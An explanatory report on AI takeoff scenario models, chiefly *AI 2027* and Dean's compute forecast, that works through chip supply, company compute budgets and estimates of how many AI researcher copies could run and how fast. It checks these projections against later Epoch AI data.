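# Scenario models of AI takeoff: how they project the number and speed of AI researchers

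## What takeoff scenario models count

Takeoff scenario models are calculations of how fast AI could advance once AI systems do much of AI research. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability, and its speed is measured by how long that period lasts. A forecaster usually starts by estimating how many chips a company will own, how many AI researchers those chips could run at once and how fast each would work, and then estimates how much they would speed up research.

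The most fully documented example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 parallel copies of Agent-3, a model that codes better than any human engineer. *AI 2027* equates this workforce with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, which amounts to the labour of 1.5 million top coders. But OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because of bottlenecks elsewhere in research and diminishing returns to coding labour.

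### Chips, tokens and copies

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and inference runs the finished model. Both consist of arithmetic, which forecasters count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In *AI 2027*, training takes 3×10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4×10²⁷ for the fictional Agent-1, 200 times as much as for GPT-4.

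Companies own many types of chip, so forecasters convert their chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a numerical precision common in training. At that rate, Agent-1's training would take about 127,000 H100s running nonstop for a year. It would take more in practice, because chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data.

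Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word. Each token takes a certain amount of arithmetic, so a stock of chips can produce only so many tokens a day. In takeoff models, a "copy" is one parallel stream of work. Many copies can share the same chips, which hold the weights once and compute the next token for many streams together. Each copy has its own instructions and record of the task, so one can debug a program while another plans an experiment.

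A company can run many copies of one trained model because it pays the high cost of training only once, and duplicating the weights costs almost nothing. Unlike a second human expert, who takes as long to educate as the first, another copy needs only inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model. A company that has just trained a large model already owns many chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. Their estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as current systems do, which nobody can check until such an AI exists.

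Forecasters use "speed" to mean two things. Thinking speed is how fast a copy produces tokens, relative to a human rate that *AI 2027* sets at 10 words a second. Task speed is how fast the copy finishes a piece of work compared with a person. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person has a task speed below 30 if it makes many false starts, and above 30 if it solves problems in fewer steps. The number of copies can also differ from the number of human-equivalent workers, where one such worker is the amount of AI work that matches one person's output. In the March 2027 example, four copies of Agent-3 match one very fast top coder.

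### The chain of calculation

The calculation is a feedback loop. A company sets aside a share of its chips to run AI researchers. The number of copies it can run is that share's computing power divided by what one copy needs, and the company can choose to run fewer copies at a higher speed or more at a lower speed. The number of copies, their speed and their skill together determine the amount of research labour. This labour produces better software only when combined with experiments, which need their own chips. Better software makes the AI able to do more of the research or reduces the computing power it needs to run, so the same chips can then support a larger or more capable workforce.

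*AI 2027* gives numbers for successive rounds of this cycle. By June 2027, OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments, and its algorithmic progress is 10 times as fast as it would be without AI. By September it has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. It runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the speedup in algorithmic progress is also about 50 times. Between March and September, the number of copies grows by half and their speed by two thirds, while the speedup in algorithmic progress grows from 4 times to 50 times. Most of the acceleration in the story therefore comes from the copies getting better at research, and their number matters much less than the headline figure of 200,000 suggests.

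Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some processes, such as a three-month training run, take time. All four affect how fast research labour produces software progress, so even an exact count of AI copies would not determine the pace of research.

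A few groups have made most of the models. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its original calculations in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single simulation of the whole process. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, built the earlier Full Takeoff Model and, with his colleague Houlden, a model of AI progress driven by software alone. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on chips and training runs, made GATE, which also models how AI and the wider economy affect each other. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, and several of the models use those measurements as an input.

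### More computing power and better software

AI improves because companies use more computing power and use it more efficiently. The efficiency gains come from better algorithms, training data and code, and forecasters call them software progress or, more loosely, algorithmic progress. Forecasters combine both sources of improvement in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company doubles its training compute and finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

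*AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to better software and half to more computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, gives software a somewhat larger share. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Together these make effective compute grow 13-fold a year, with software responsible for a little over 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. He called his inputs "basically educated guesses" and said that estimates of algorithmic progress remain highly uncertain.

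The split matters because automated researchers speed up software far more easily than they speed up the supply of chips. A company can apply a better algorithm to its next model almost at once, whereas a better chip design has to pass through factories and construction sites. Suppose that software normally contributes a share *s* of progress, that AI makes software progress *m* times as fast, and that chips keep arriving at the usual rate. Total progress then speeds up by

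*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*).

With *s* at one half and *m* at 10, as in OpenBrain's June 2027, the result is 5.5, which *AI 2027* gives as about 5. March's fourfold gain becomes a 2.5-fold gain in AI progress as a whole. Two people can therefore correctly quote very different speed-ups for the same company on the same day.

### The progress multiplier

The *m* in that formula is the progress multiplier, which relates the number of AI workers to the pace of research. In early 2026 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without it, so its multiplier is 1.5. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the term more strictly. It compares two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI in its research as usual and one that cannot use any AI from after 2024. Neither version may add much computing power. If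 the second needs *N* weeks to make the progress the first makes in one week, the multiplier is *N*.

The definition covers all of those weeks, including the wait for experiments to finish, so an engineer who writes code ten times as fast does not multiply progress by ten if most of the week is spent waiting for results. The multiplier is also hard to observe, since the company without AI used for comparison doesn't exist. So Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on reasoning about the steps of research and on surveys of AI researchers.

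By late 2026, an outside group, METR, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They stressed that this is a much bigger effect than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. The 1.7 figure covers overall progress, so it isn't directly comparable with a multiplier for software alone.

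A multiplier is a relative speed, so a large one shortens the time it takes to find the remaining improvements but does not increase their number. *AI 2027* gives an example. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has halved every year under human researchers, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another 5 to 10 years, the automated researchers run into them after 18 to 37 days. The cost halves 5 to 10 times in total and then levels off. In the scenario, OpenBrain nears such a limit in September 2027, when it makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week and will soon exhaust what Agent-4's basic design allows.

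### Scenarios, models and forecasts

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a single detailed story in which each event has a date. The detail makes the story useful to argue with but less likely to come true. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said the team aimed for the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail. Choosing the most likely event for every month would have made the story too calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens within two years is about 52%. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably still had too few surprises.

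A model is a set of equations with inputs that a user can change. Kwa's model has 8 inputs, and by his count the AI Futures Model has 33. Modellers usually give each input a range of values, draw from the ranges many times and look at the spread of results. The results are only as reliable as the equations and inputs, and sometimes depend almost entirely on one input. Kwa found that a single setting in the AI Futures Model could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do gets easier or harder than the last. This sensitivity was one reason he built a simpler model.

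A forecast is a person's own set of probabilities, made after weighing a model's output against what the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland ran the AI Futures Project's model with his own inputs and got a 43% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under three years. He raised this to 60% in his forecast, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, all of which could contribute to a takeoff that software alone could not complete.

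A single project can publish all of these, as *AI 2027* did. Its *Research* page has five supplements to the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals of AI systems. The results differ, and there is no reason they should agree. For example, they give different dates for the superhuman coder, an AI that does the best engineer's coding work 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. It arrives in March 2027 in the story, but the timelines model gave a median of December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030. In November 2025 the team added a note to the story explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

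The story was only partly based on the calculations. Lifland told AXRP that the computing-power forecast was ready early and went more or less straight into the text. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but mainly they explain the team's reasoning.

### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

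Forecasters use "timelines" for the date at which AI reaches some level and "takeoff" for what happens afterwards. The two can vary independently, since AI could automate research in 2027 and take twenty years to become superintelligent, or automate it in 2040 and take three months. *AI 2027* has a supplement for each. Its *Timelines Forecast* covers the arrival of the superhuman coder. For the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimated the time from there to artificial superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at virtually every cognitive task. Their median was about a year, ending in April 2028, but even with the start date fixed, their 80% range ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

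Kwa's model covers only the start of takeoff. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is mid-2032. It doesn't estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate ability. Research taste is the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments and learning from the results, and in the AI Futures Model, superhuman research taste drives the later acceleration.

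Forecasts of when takeoff will start have shifted substantially in both directions. The AI Futures Model put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the work of the best human one, to arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

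There is less evidence about how long takeoff will last than about when it will start, because nobody has yet observed one. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust the AI Futures Project's model very much on timelines, and trusted it even less on takeoff speed. The length of takeoff also depends partly on when it starts. A company that automates its research later will probably own more chips by then, so it can run more copies of its AI researchers and more experiments from the first day. *Takeoff Forecast* left this out by assuming no growth in training compute after the start, while the AI Futures Model calculates start and length together and includes growth in the stock of chips throughout.

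## How much computing power the projections assume

The chip figures in *AI 2027* come from its supplement on computing power, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). The supplement estimates that in the last quarter of 2027 the world would have about 100 million H100-equivalent AI chips (H100e), the leading company would use 15 million of them, and 6% of that company's chips would run AI researchers.

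### The world's stock of chips

Dean estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power equaled 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 and projected that it would reach 100 million by December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year. He counted only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. The growth rate is the product of two trends. Computing power per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year, and the total area of AI chips produced grows 1.65-fold a year.

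The assumed 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip performance per unit of area continues a historical trend, and Dean checked the figure against Nvidia's plans. He expected the company's Rubin chip, due for wide use in 2027, to do six times as many operations per second as the H100. Rubin also has about 2.4 times the area, so the gain per unit of area is 2.5-fold over three years, or 1.35-fold a year. Nvidia has roughly kept to that schedule and had begun shipping Rubin chips by autumn 2026, though Epoch AI noted that it had booked no sales of them by July.

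The 1.65 growth factor for chip output depends on three manufacturing steps. Factories make processors on silicon wafers, memory makers produce the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply the processors with data, and advanced packaging joins the two. Output can grow only as fast as the step with the least capacity allows.

Dean expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip production through 2027. Capacity for each had grown about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and their main suppliers, TSMC and SK Hynix, were planning for about 1.6-fold growth a year after that. He guessed that the suppliers would beat their plans and double capacity each year, but that newer designs would be harder to make, which would divide annual growth by 1.2 and leave it at about 1.65-fold. Wafers were more plentiful, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023. AI chip makers could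 therefore grow for years by taking capacity from phones and PCs. Dean thought they would run out of capacity to take after 2027, and that growth in chip production would then fall to about 1.25-fold a year.

Later data support Dean's choice of bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, close to the doubling Dean assumed. Packaging was the tightest constraint until early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the tightest constraint and will probably remain so through 2027, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*,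 used memory shipments to project chip supply through that year.

Dean's growth rate does not take electric power into account. He calculated the chips' power needs afterwards and got 62 gigawatts (GW) worldwide in 2027, up from 9 GW in 2024. About 50 GW of this would be in the United States, roughly 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Although that share is small, a data centre needs its power at one site and on time, and the forecast does not account for delayed grid connections.

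Other writers start from similar or faster growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about 4.5-fold a year, and inference compute 2.5-fold. Dean has training runs growing about fivefold a year, from 10²⁷ FLOP for a run ending in May 2025 to 2×10²⁸ for one ending in March 2027. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined how long fourfold annual growth could last and concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year from Dean's March 2027 figure, they would reach that size before the end of 2028.

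### The leading company's share

Dean estimated that OpenAI was using 460,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024, about 5% of the world's stock. He assumed for illustration that OpenAI would still lead in 2027 and use 15–20% of the stock by then. In his projection, the leader's share grows about 1.5-fold a year and the stock grows 2.25-fold, so the leader's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years.

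Dean expected this concentration for two reasons. He projected that the leader's revenue would rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, which would pay for many chips. He also expected large technology companies to move chips away from their older businesses. Google and Meta were using only about 30% of their AI chips to develop advanced AI, and most of the rest ran recommendation systems. He projected that those shares would rise to 90% at Google and 80% at Meta. In his projection for 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together devote about 65% of the world's AI compute to advanced AI.

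This source of growth is temporary. A share that starts at 20% and grows 1.5-fold a year passes 100% in four years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the same five developers probably used under half of the world total at the end of 2025, so they still had room to expand. Once they use most of the world's chips, their growth has to slow to the rate of chip production. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require more than doubling world spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Money was already getting tighter in June 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

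### How the company divides its chips

Dean then divided the leading company's computing power among six uses. The last column describes the version of the story in which OpenBrain keeps racing its rivals.

| Use of computing power | 2024 | 2025 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |
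| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The biggest change is in computing power for experiments, which grows from about 10,000 H100e in 2024 to more than 5 million. Dean reasoned that once AI does the research, the company will have plenty of labour but too few chips to test its ideas on. He kept the share for running AI researchers at 6% because a larger workforce would take chips from the experiments it needs. Customers get a smaller share because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them in its own research, but the number of chips serving customers still grows more than 20-fold.

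The computing power for AI researchers in the last quarter of 2027 is therefore

15 million H100e × 6% = 0.9 million H100e,

which Dean rounded up to 1 million. For the first quarter the same sum is 7 million × 6%, or about 0.4 million. These are the chips that he converted into copies.

Some inputs to this product are more reliable than others. Dean labelled his work on chip production and on the companies' shares "uncertain but informed", meaning a forecast from limited public information. He called the internal budget "a best guess not an informed forecast", and wrote that it depends far more than the chip supply does on AI advancing as fast as in the story. So the 15 million is based partly on factory plans and company accounts, while the 6% is a judgement about what a company would do in a situation no company had yet faced.

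### How the forecast has held up

Most of the figures that can test the forecast come from Epoch AI. Epoch estimated the world's stock of chips by counting those sold and adjusting for those not yet installed. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimated OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity the company had disclosed, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. It converted this capacity into H100 equivalents (H100e) using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling and the power each type draws.

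| Quantity | Dean's figure | Later estimate | Dean's figure was |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18M H100e | 20M sold, 12–16M running | about right |
| Yearly growth in new computing power | 2.2 to 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold | slightly low |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | 384,000 or 506,000 | about right |
| Leading company, around the end of 2025 | 1.6M H100e | 1.74M | slightly low |
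| Its compute spending in 2025 | $16B | $16.3B | about right |
| Its compute spending in 2026 | $40B | $50B planned | low |
| xAI, end of 2025 | 1.5M H100e | 615,000 | high |
| Chips owned by Google, end of 2025 | 4M H100e | 5M | low |
| Share of leader's compute serving customers, 2025 | 30% | about 50% | low |

Dean's 18 million is a count of chips produced, so the closest comparison is with the 20 million sold. The difference is well within the error, since most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have ranges that span about a factor of two. The figures are also close because two errors partly cancelled. Dean had the stock starting 2025 at 8.5 million H100e and roughly doubling, while Epoch's estimate that it tripled during the year implies a start of just under 7 million.

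*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, total sales would reach about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026 and 135 million by the end of 2027. Dean projected 40 million and 100 million. The memory shortage could slow this growth, and some of the chips would not yet be installed, but Dean's world total no longer looks aggressive.

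Dean's figure for the leading company has held up just as well. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI has a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and a separate calculation from the company's spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agree less closely for 2024, so the table has two figures for that year. Epoch also cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which suggests another fourfold increase in computing power, to about 7 million H100e. Dean's budget has the leader using 7 million in the first quarter of 2027. OpenAI's internal target for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Dean projected 10 GW. These later figures are plans and forecasts, so they show only that the industry was aiming for growth similar to his projection.

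Dean did worse on how the chips would be divided among companies. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but it ended the year with less than half the total that would have given it. In 2026 it agreed to rent one of its main data centres to Anthropic. Google had about a quarter of the world's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, whereas Dean had expected its share to fall gradually from 21%. He put China's share of the AI compute used worldwide at 12–14%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that about 10% of the computing power shipped since 2022 had gone to China, but Dean also counted chips that Chinese companies use in Malaysia and Singapore.

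The largest error that matters for the workforce is in the internal budget. Dean gave customers 30% of compute, but OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic was closer to his split, since most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. Dean may also have misjudged the division within research. He gave 40% of all compute to training runs and 4% to experiments, whereas Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because he counted attempts at next-generation models as training runs. Nobody has published a figure precise enough to test the 6%.

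H100e is also an imperfect measure of how many AI agents chips can run, because it measures arithmetic, while the speed at which chips run a model often depends on their memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast that is right about H100e can therefore still underestimate the number of agents.

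### What an error does to the workforce

Dean projects 600,000 copies in the last quarter of 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second. The table below keeps the model and its speed fixed and changes one or two inputs at a time. It assumes that any chips taken from the AI researchers go to experiments, and vice versa.

| Case | Chips running AI researchers | Copies | Chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
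| Dean's forecast | 0.90M H100e | 600,000 | 5.3M H100e |
| Half the world stock | 0.45M | 300,000 | 2.6M |
| 3% for AI researchers | 0.45M | 300,000 | 5.7M |
| Half the stock and 3% | 0.23M | 150,000 | 2.9M |
| 12% for AI researchers | 1.80M | 1,200,000 | 4.4M |

Halving either the stock of chips or the 6% share leaves 300,000 copies, but halving the stock also halves the number of experiments the company can run. If the company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, however, having half as many chips as expected delays it by about seven months.

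The 6% share for AI researchers could be wrong by much more than a factor of two in either direction, because it is up to the company. The company could double its AI workforce overnight by taking chips from other uses. It might also have fewer chips to spare than Dean supposed. In his budget, customers get only 13% of the leader's chips by late 2027. If they instead got half, as they did at OpenAI in 2025, and every other use shrank in proportion, the share for AI researchers would fall to about 3.4%. Even if Dean's forecast of the company's total chips were exactly right, its AI researchers would then have about 0.5 million H100e, enough for roughly 345,000 copies.

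## From computing power to a number of AI workers

To turn Dean's 0.9 million H100e into a number of workers, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing power one worker needs. Nobody knows how much arithmetic a human researcher's job takes, so forecasters have tried to infer the computing power needed from the cost of training a model, the number of words a person thinks in a day, the tokens AI uses to finish a task, and the computation in a brain. Applied to OpenAI's chips in 2025, these methods give estimates from 100,000 to 80 million workers.

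### Reusing the training cluster

In the simplest approach, the forecaster infers how many chips a company has from the size of the training run and assumes that the company then runs the model on the same cluster.

The calculation uses two rules of thumb. To produce one token, a model with *N* parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) does about 2*N* FLOP, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training on one token costs about 6*N*: 2*N* to run the model forward and about 4*N* to work out how each parameter should change. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes 6*ND* FLOP. If training lasts *T* seconds, the cluster does 6*ND*/*T* FLOP per second, and once it switches to running the model it can produce

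(6*ND* / *T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* / *T* tokens per second.

If each copy produces *v* tokens a second, then

copies = 3*D* / (*vT*).

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 1.7 million tokens a second. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text, so the same cluster could then produce about 5.2 million tokens a second. *AI 2027* puts human thinking at 10 words a second, which is roughly 13 tokens. At that speed, the cluster could run 400,000 copies of the model.

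The model's size, *N*, cancels out. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing power to run, but the company also needs a cluster ten times as large to train it on the same data in the same 100 days. A forecaster can therefore use the formula without knowing *N*, which leading companies rarely publish.

The formula assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic per second in inference as in training. They usually do less, because a model generates one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If *e* is the efficiency of inference relative to training, the number of copies becomes *e* × 3*D*/(*vT*). If chips run at 40% of their peak in training and 10% in inference, *e* is one quarter, and the number of copies falls from 400,000 to 100,000.

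Training on model-generated text raises the projected number of AI workers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, gave an example in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). If a model writes 32 worked solutions to each problem and trains on only 5 of them, each training token takes as much computing power as 8.4 forward runs instead of 3. A company that trains on the same number of tokens in the same time needs a cluster 2.8 times as large, which can run 2.8 times as many copies of the model.

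### Four early counts

In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Tom Davidson estimated in April 2023 that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. His calculation, given in a footnote, used an outside estimate of 3×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training and assumed that training lasted four months, which implies a cluster doing 3×10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At about 10¹² FLOP per token, the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. The cluster couldn't store a separate set of weights for each copy, but copies can share them.

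Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times both the parameters and the training data of the previous model. OpenAI could then run millions of copies of GPT-5 and tens of millions of GPT-6. In the formula, all of this growth comes from the data, because the extra parameters cancel. If a company ran short of training data and couldn't find or generate more, its number of copies would stop growing in this way.

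Holden Karnofsky published a much larger number in 2022, in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined that around 2036 a company would use 10³⁰ FLOP to train the first AI able to do nearly any job a person can do remotely, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the training compute by that rate gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky therefore wrote that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

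Karnofsky's number measures an amount of work, whereas Davidson's is the number of copies running at one moment. Over the four months that training took, Davidson's 300,000 copies would do 100,000 years of work. Karnofsky's figure is about 3,000 times that. He assumed a training run 33,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and copies that each need ten times as much computing power.

Steinhardt also counted years of work, for a model he expected in 2030. He started from GPT-3. The compute used to train it would be enough for it to produce 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 years of nonstop thought at a human speed of 500 tokens a minute. He expected the 2030 model to take 33,000 times as much compute to train. Under his scaling rule, training data and the resulting years of work grow with the square root of training compute, so both would grow about 180-fold. GPT-3 had also been four times too large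 for its training compute, and correcting this quadruples the result to 2.5 million years. He lowered that to 1.8 million because companies might run short of text, and gave about even odds that the true number would fall between 400,000 and 10 million. Since he expected the model to work at five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could do that work in 2.4 months.

By the same method, Steinhardt estimated 130,000 years for GPT-4, close to Davidson's result. For a training run as large as Karnofsky's, he would have expected about 18 million years. This is lower than Karnofsky's 300 million because Steinhardt forecast that models would grow with training runs, so a copy thinking at human speed would need nearly 2×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, almost 20 times what Karnofsky assumed.

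In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that companies might run 100 million human-equivalents soon after they develop AI that can do a human expert's work. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the price of a token roughly flat as models improved. He also equated human thought with 100 tokens a minute. Steinhardt used 500, and Davidson used ten a second, or 600 a minute. With the same chips, Aschenbrenner's lower rate alone would make his count five or six times as high as theirs.

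AI companies use this reasoning too. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asked readers to picture the result as a country of 50 million geniuses.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a company using its training cluster to run copies of a model has nowhere to train the next one. It roughly guesses that AI companies use 60% of their computing power for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments, so chips for AI researchers would have to come from one of these uses. The objection to using the whole training cluster is sound. In Dean's budget for late 2027, training runs get 20% of the leading company's chips and AI researchers get 6%, so a count based on the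 training cluster would be more than three times too high. The article also concludes that a company should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than the best human's, which seems too strong, since a company could run some on a small share of its chips.

### Counting tokens

Another approach divides the number of tokens a company produces in a day by the number equivalent to a day of human work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) does this for OpenAI and GPT-5. Its central estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

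They estimated OpenAI's daily supply of tokens in two ways. The first started from computing power. From press reports, they judged that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. They assumed that these chips reached 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gave about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and they assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for other software that uses OpenAI's models, which gave 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

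The number of tokens in a day's work was much harder to estimate. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, the day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had 80 million AI workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. So Denain and colleagues also used METR's measurements of how long people take to do software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI had 2.4 to 24 million AI workers. The published estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches, although the article's one-line abstract still gives "tens of millions".

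The task-based method is better grounded because it compares finished work with finished work, but it is biased toward tasks that GPT-5 could do. Denain and colleagues noted that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, since most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any number of tokens. The 7 million is the number of AI workers OpenAI could have deployed if it had redirected all of its inference chips to tasks GPT-5 could do. Because the 19 trillion tokens were mostly going to customers, this figure is weak evidence of how many AI researchers OpenAI was running.

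*Compute as People* (Milkweed, 2025) used prices to make a similar comparison for the whole world. In METR's tests, about $80 spent on AI models matched 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 for an hour cost about twice that, so an hour of expert labour took about half an hour on one H100. At the end of 2024 the world had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, enough for 8 million workers if companies had used every chip for inference. However, token prices include the seller's profit, which Milkweed's method counts as computing power.

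### Comparing chips with brains

Forecasters can avoid using tokens by estimating how much computation a human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. A brain running nonstop at that rate does 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP a day. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would therefore support about 116,000 brains, which Denain and colleagues rounded to 100,000.

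They described this figure of 116,000 as 500 times smaller than their own estimate of 7 million, but it is only about 60 times smaller. Even that exaggerates the difference, because their digital workers work eight hours a day and the brains run for 24. If each brain counts as three workers, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which is 20 times smaller than their estimate.

The rest of the gap exists because a language model needs little arithmetic to produce words. To write at 380 words a minute, GPT-5 would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, a few hundred times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If a model at that pace did work as good as a person's, the brain method would undercount workers by a factor of hundreds. METR's results show that GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working time, so the undercount is smaller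 than that. The brain method is most useful for a hypothetical future system whose design nobody knows, because it ignores the better evidence available for existing systems. Karnofsky used it for such a hypothetical system, and his 10¹⁴ FLOP per second was a tenth of the central estimate in a report that based AI's needs on the brain's.

### Counts from 2026

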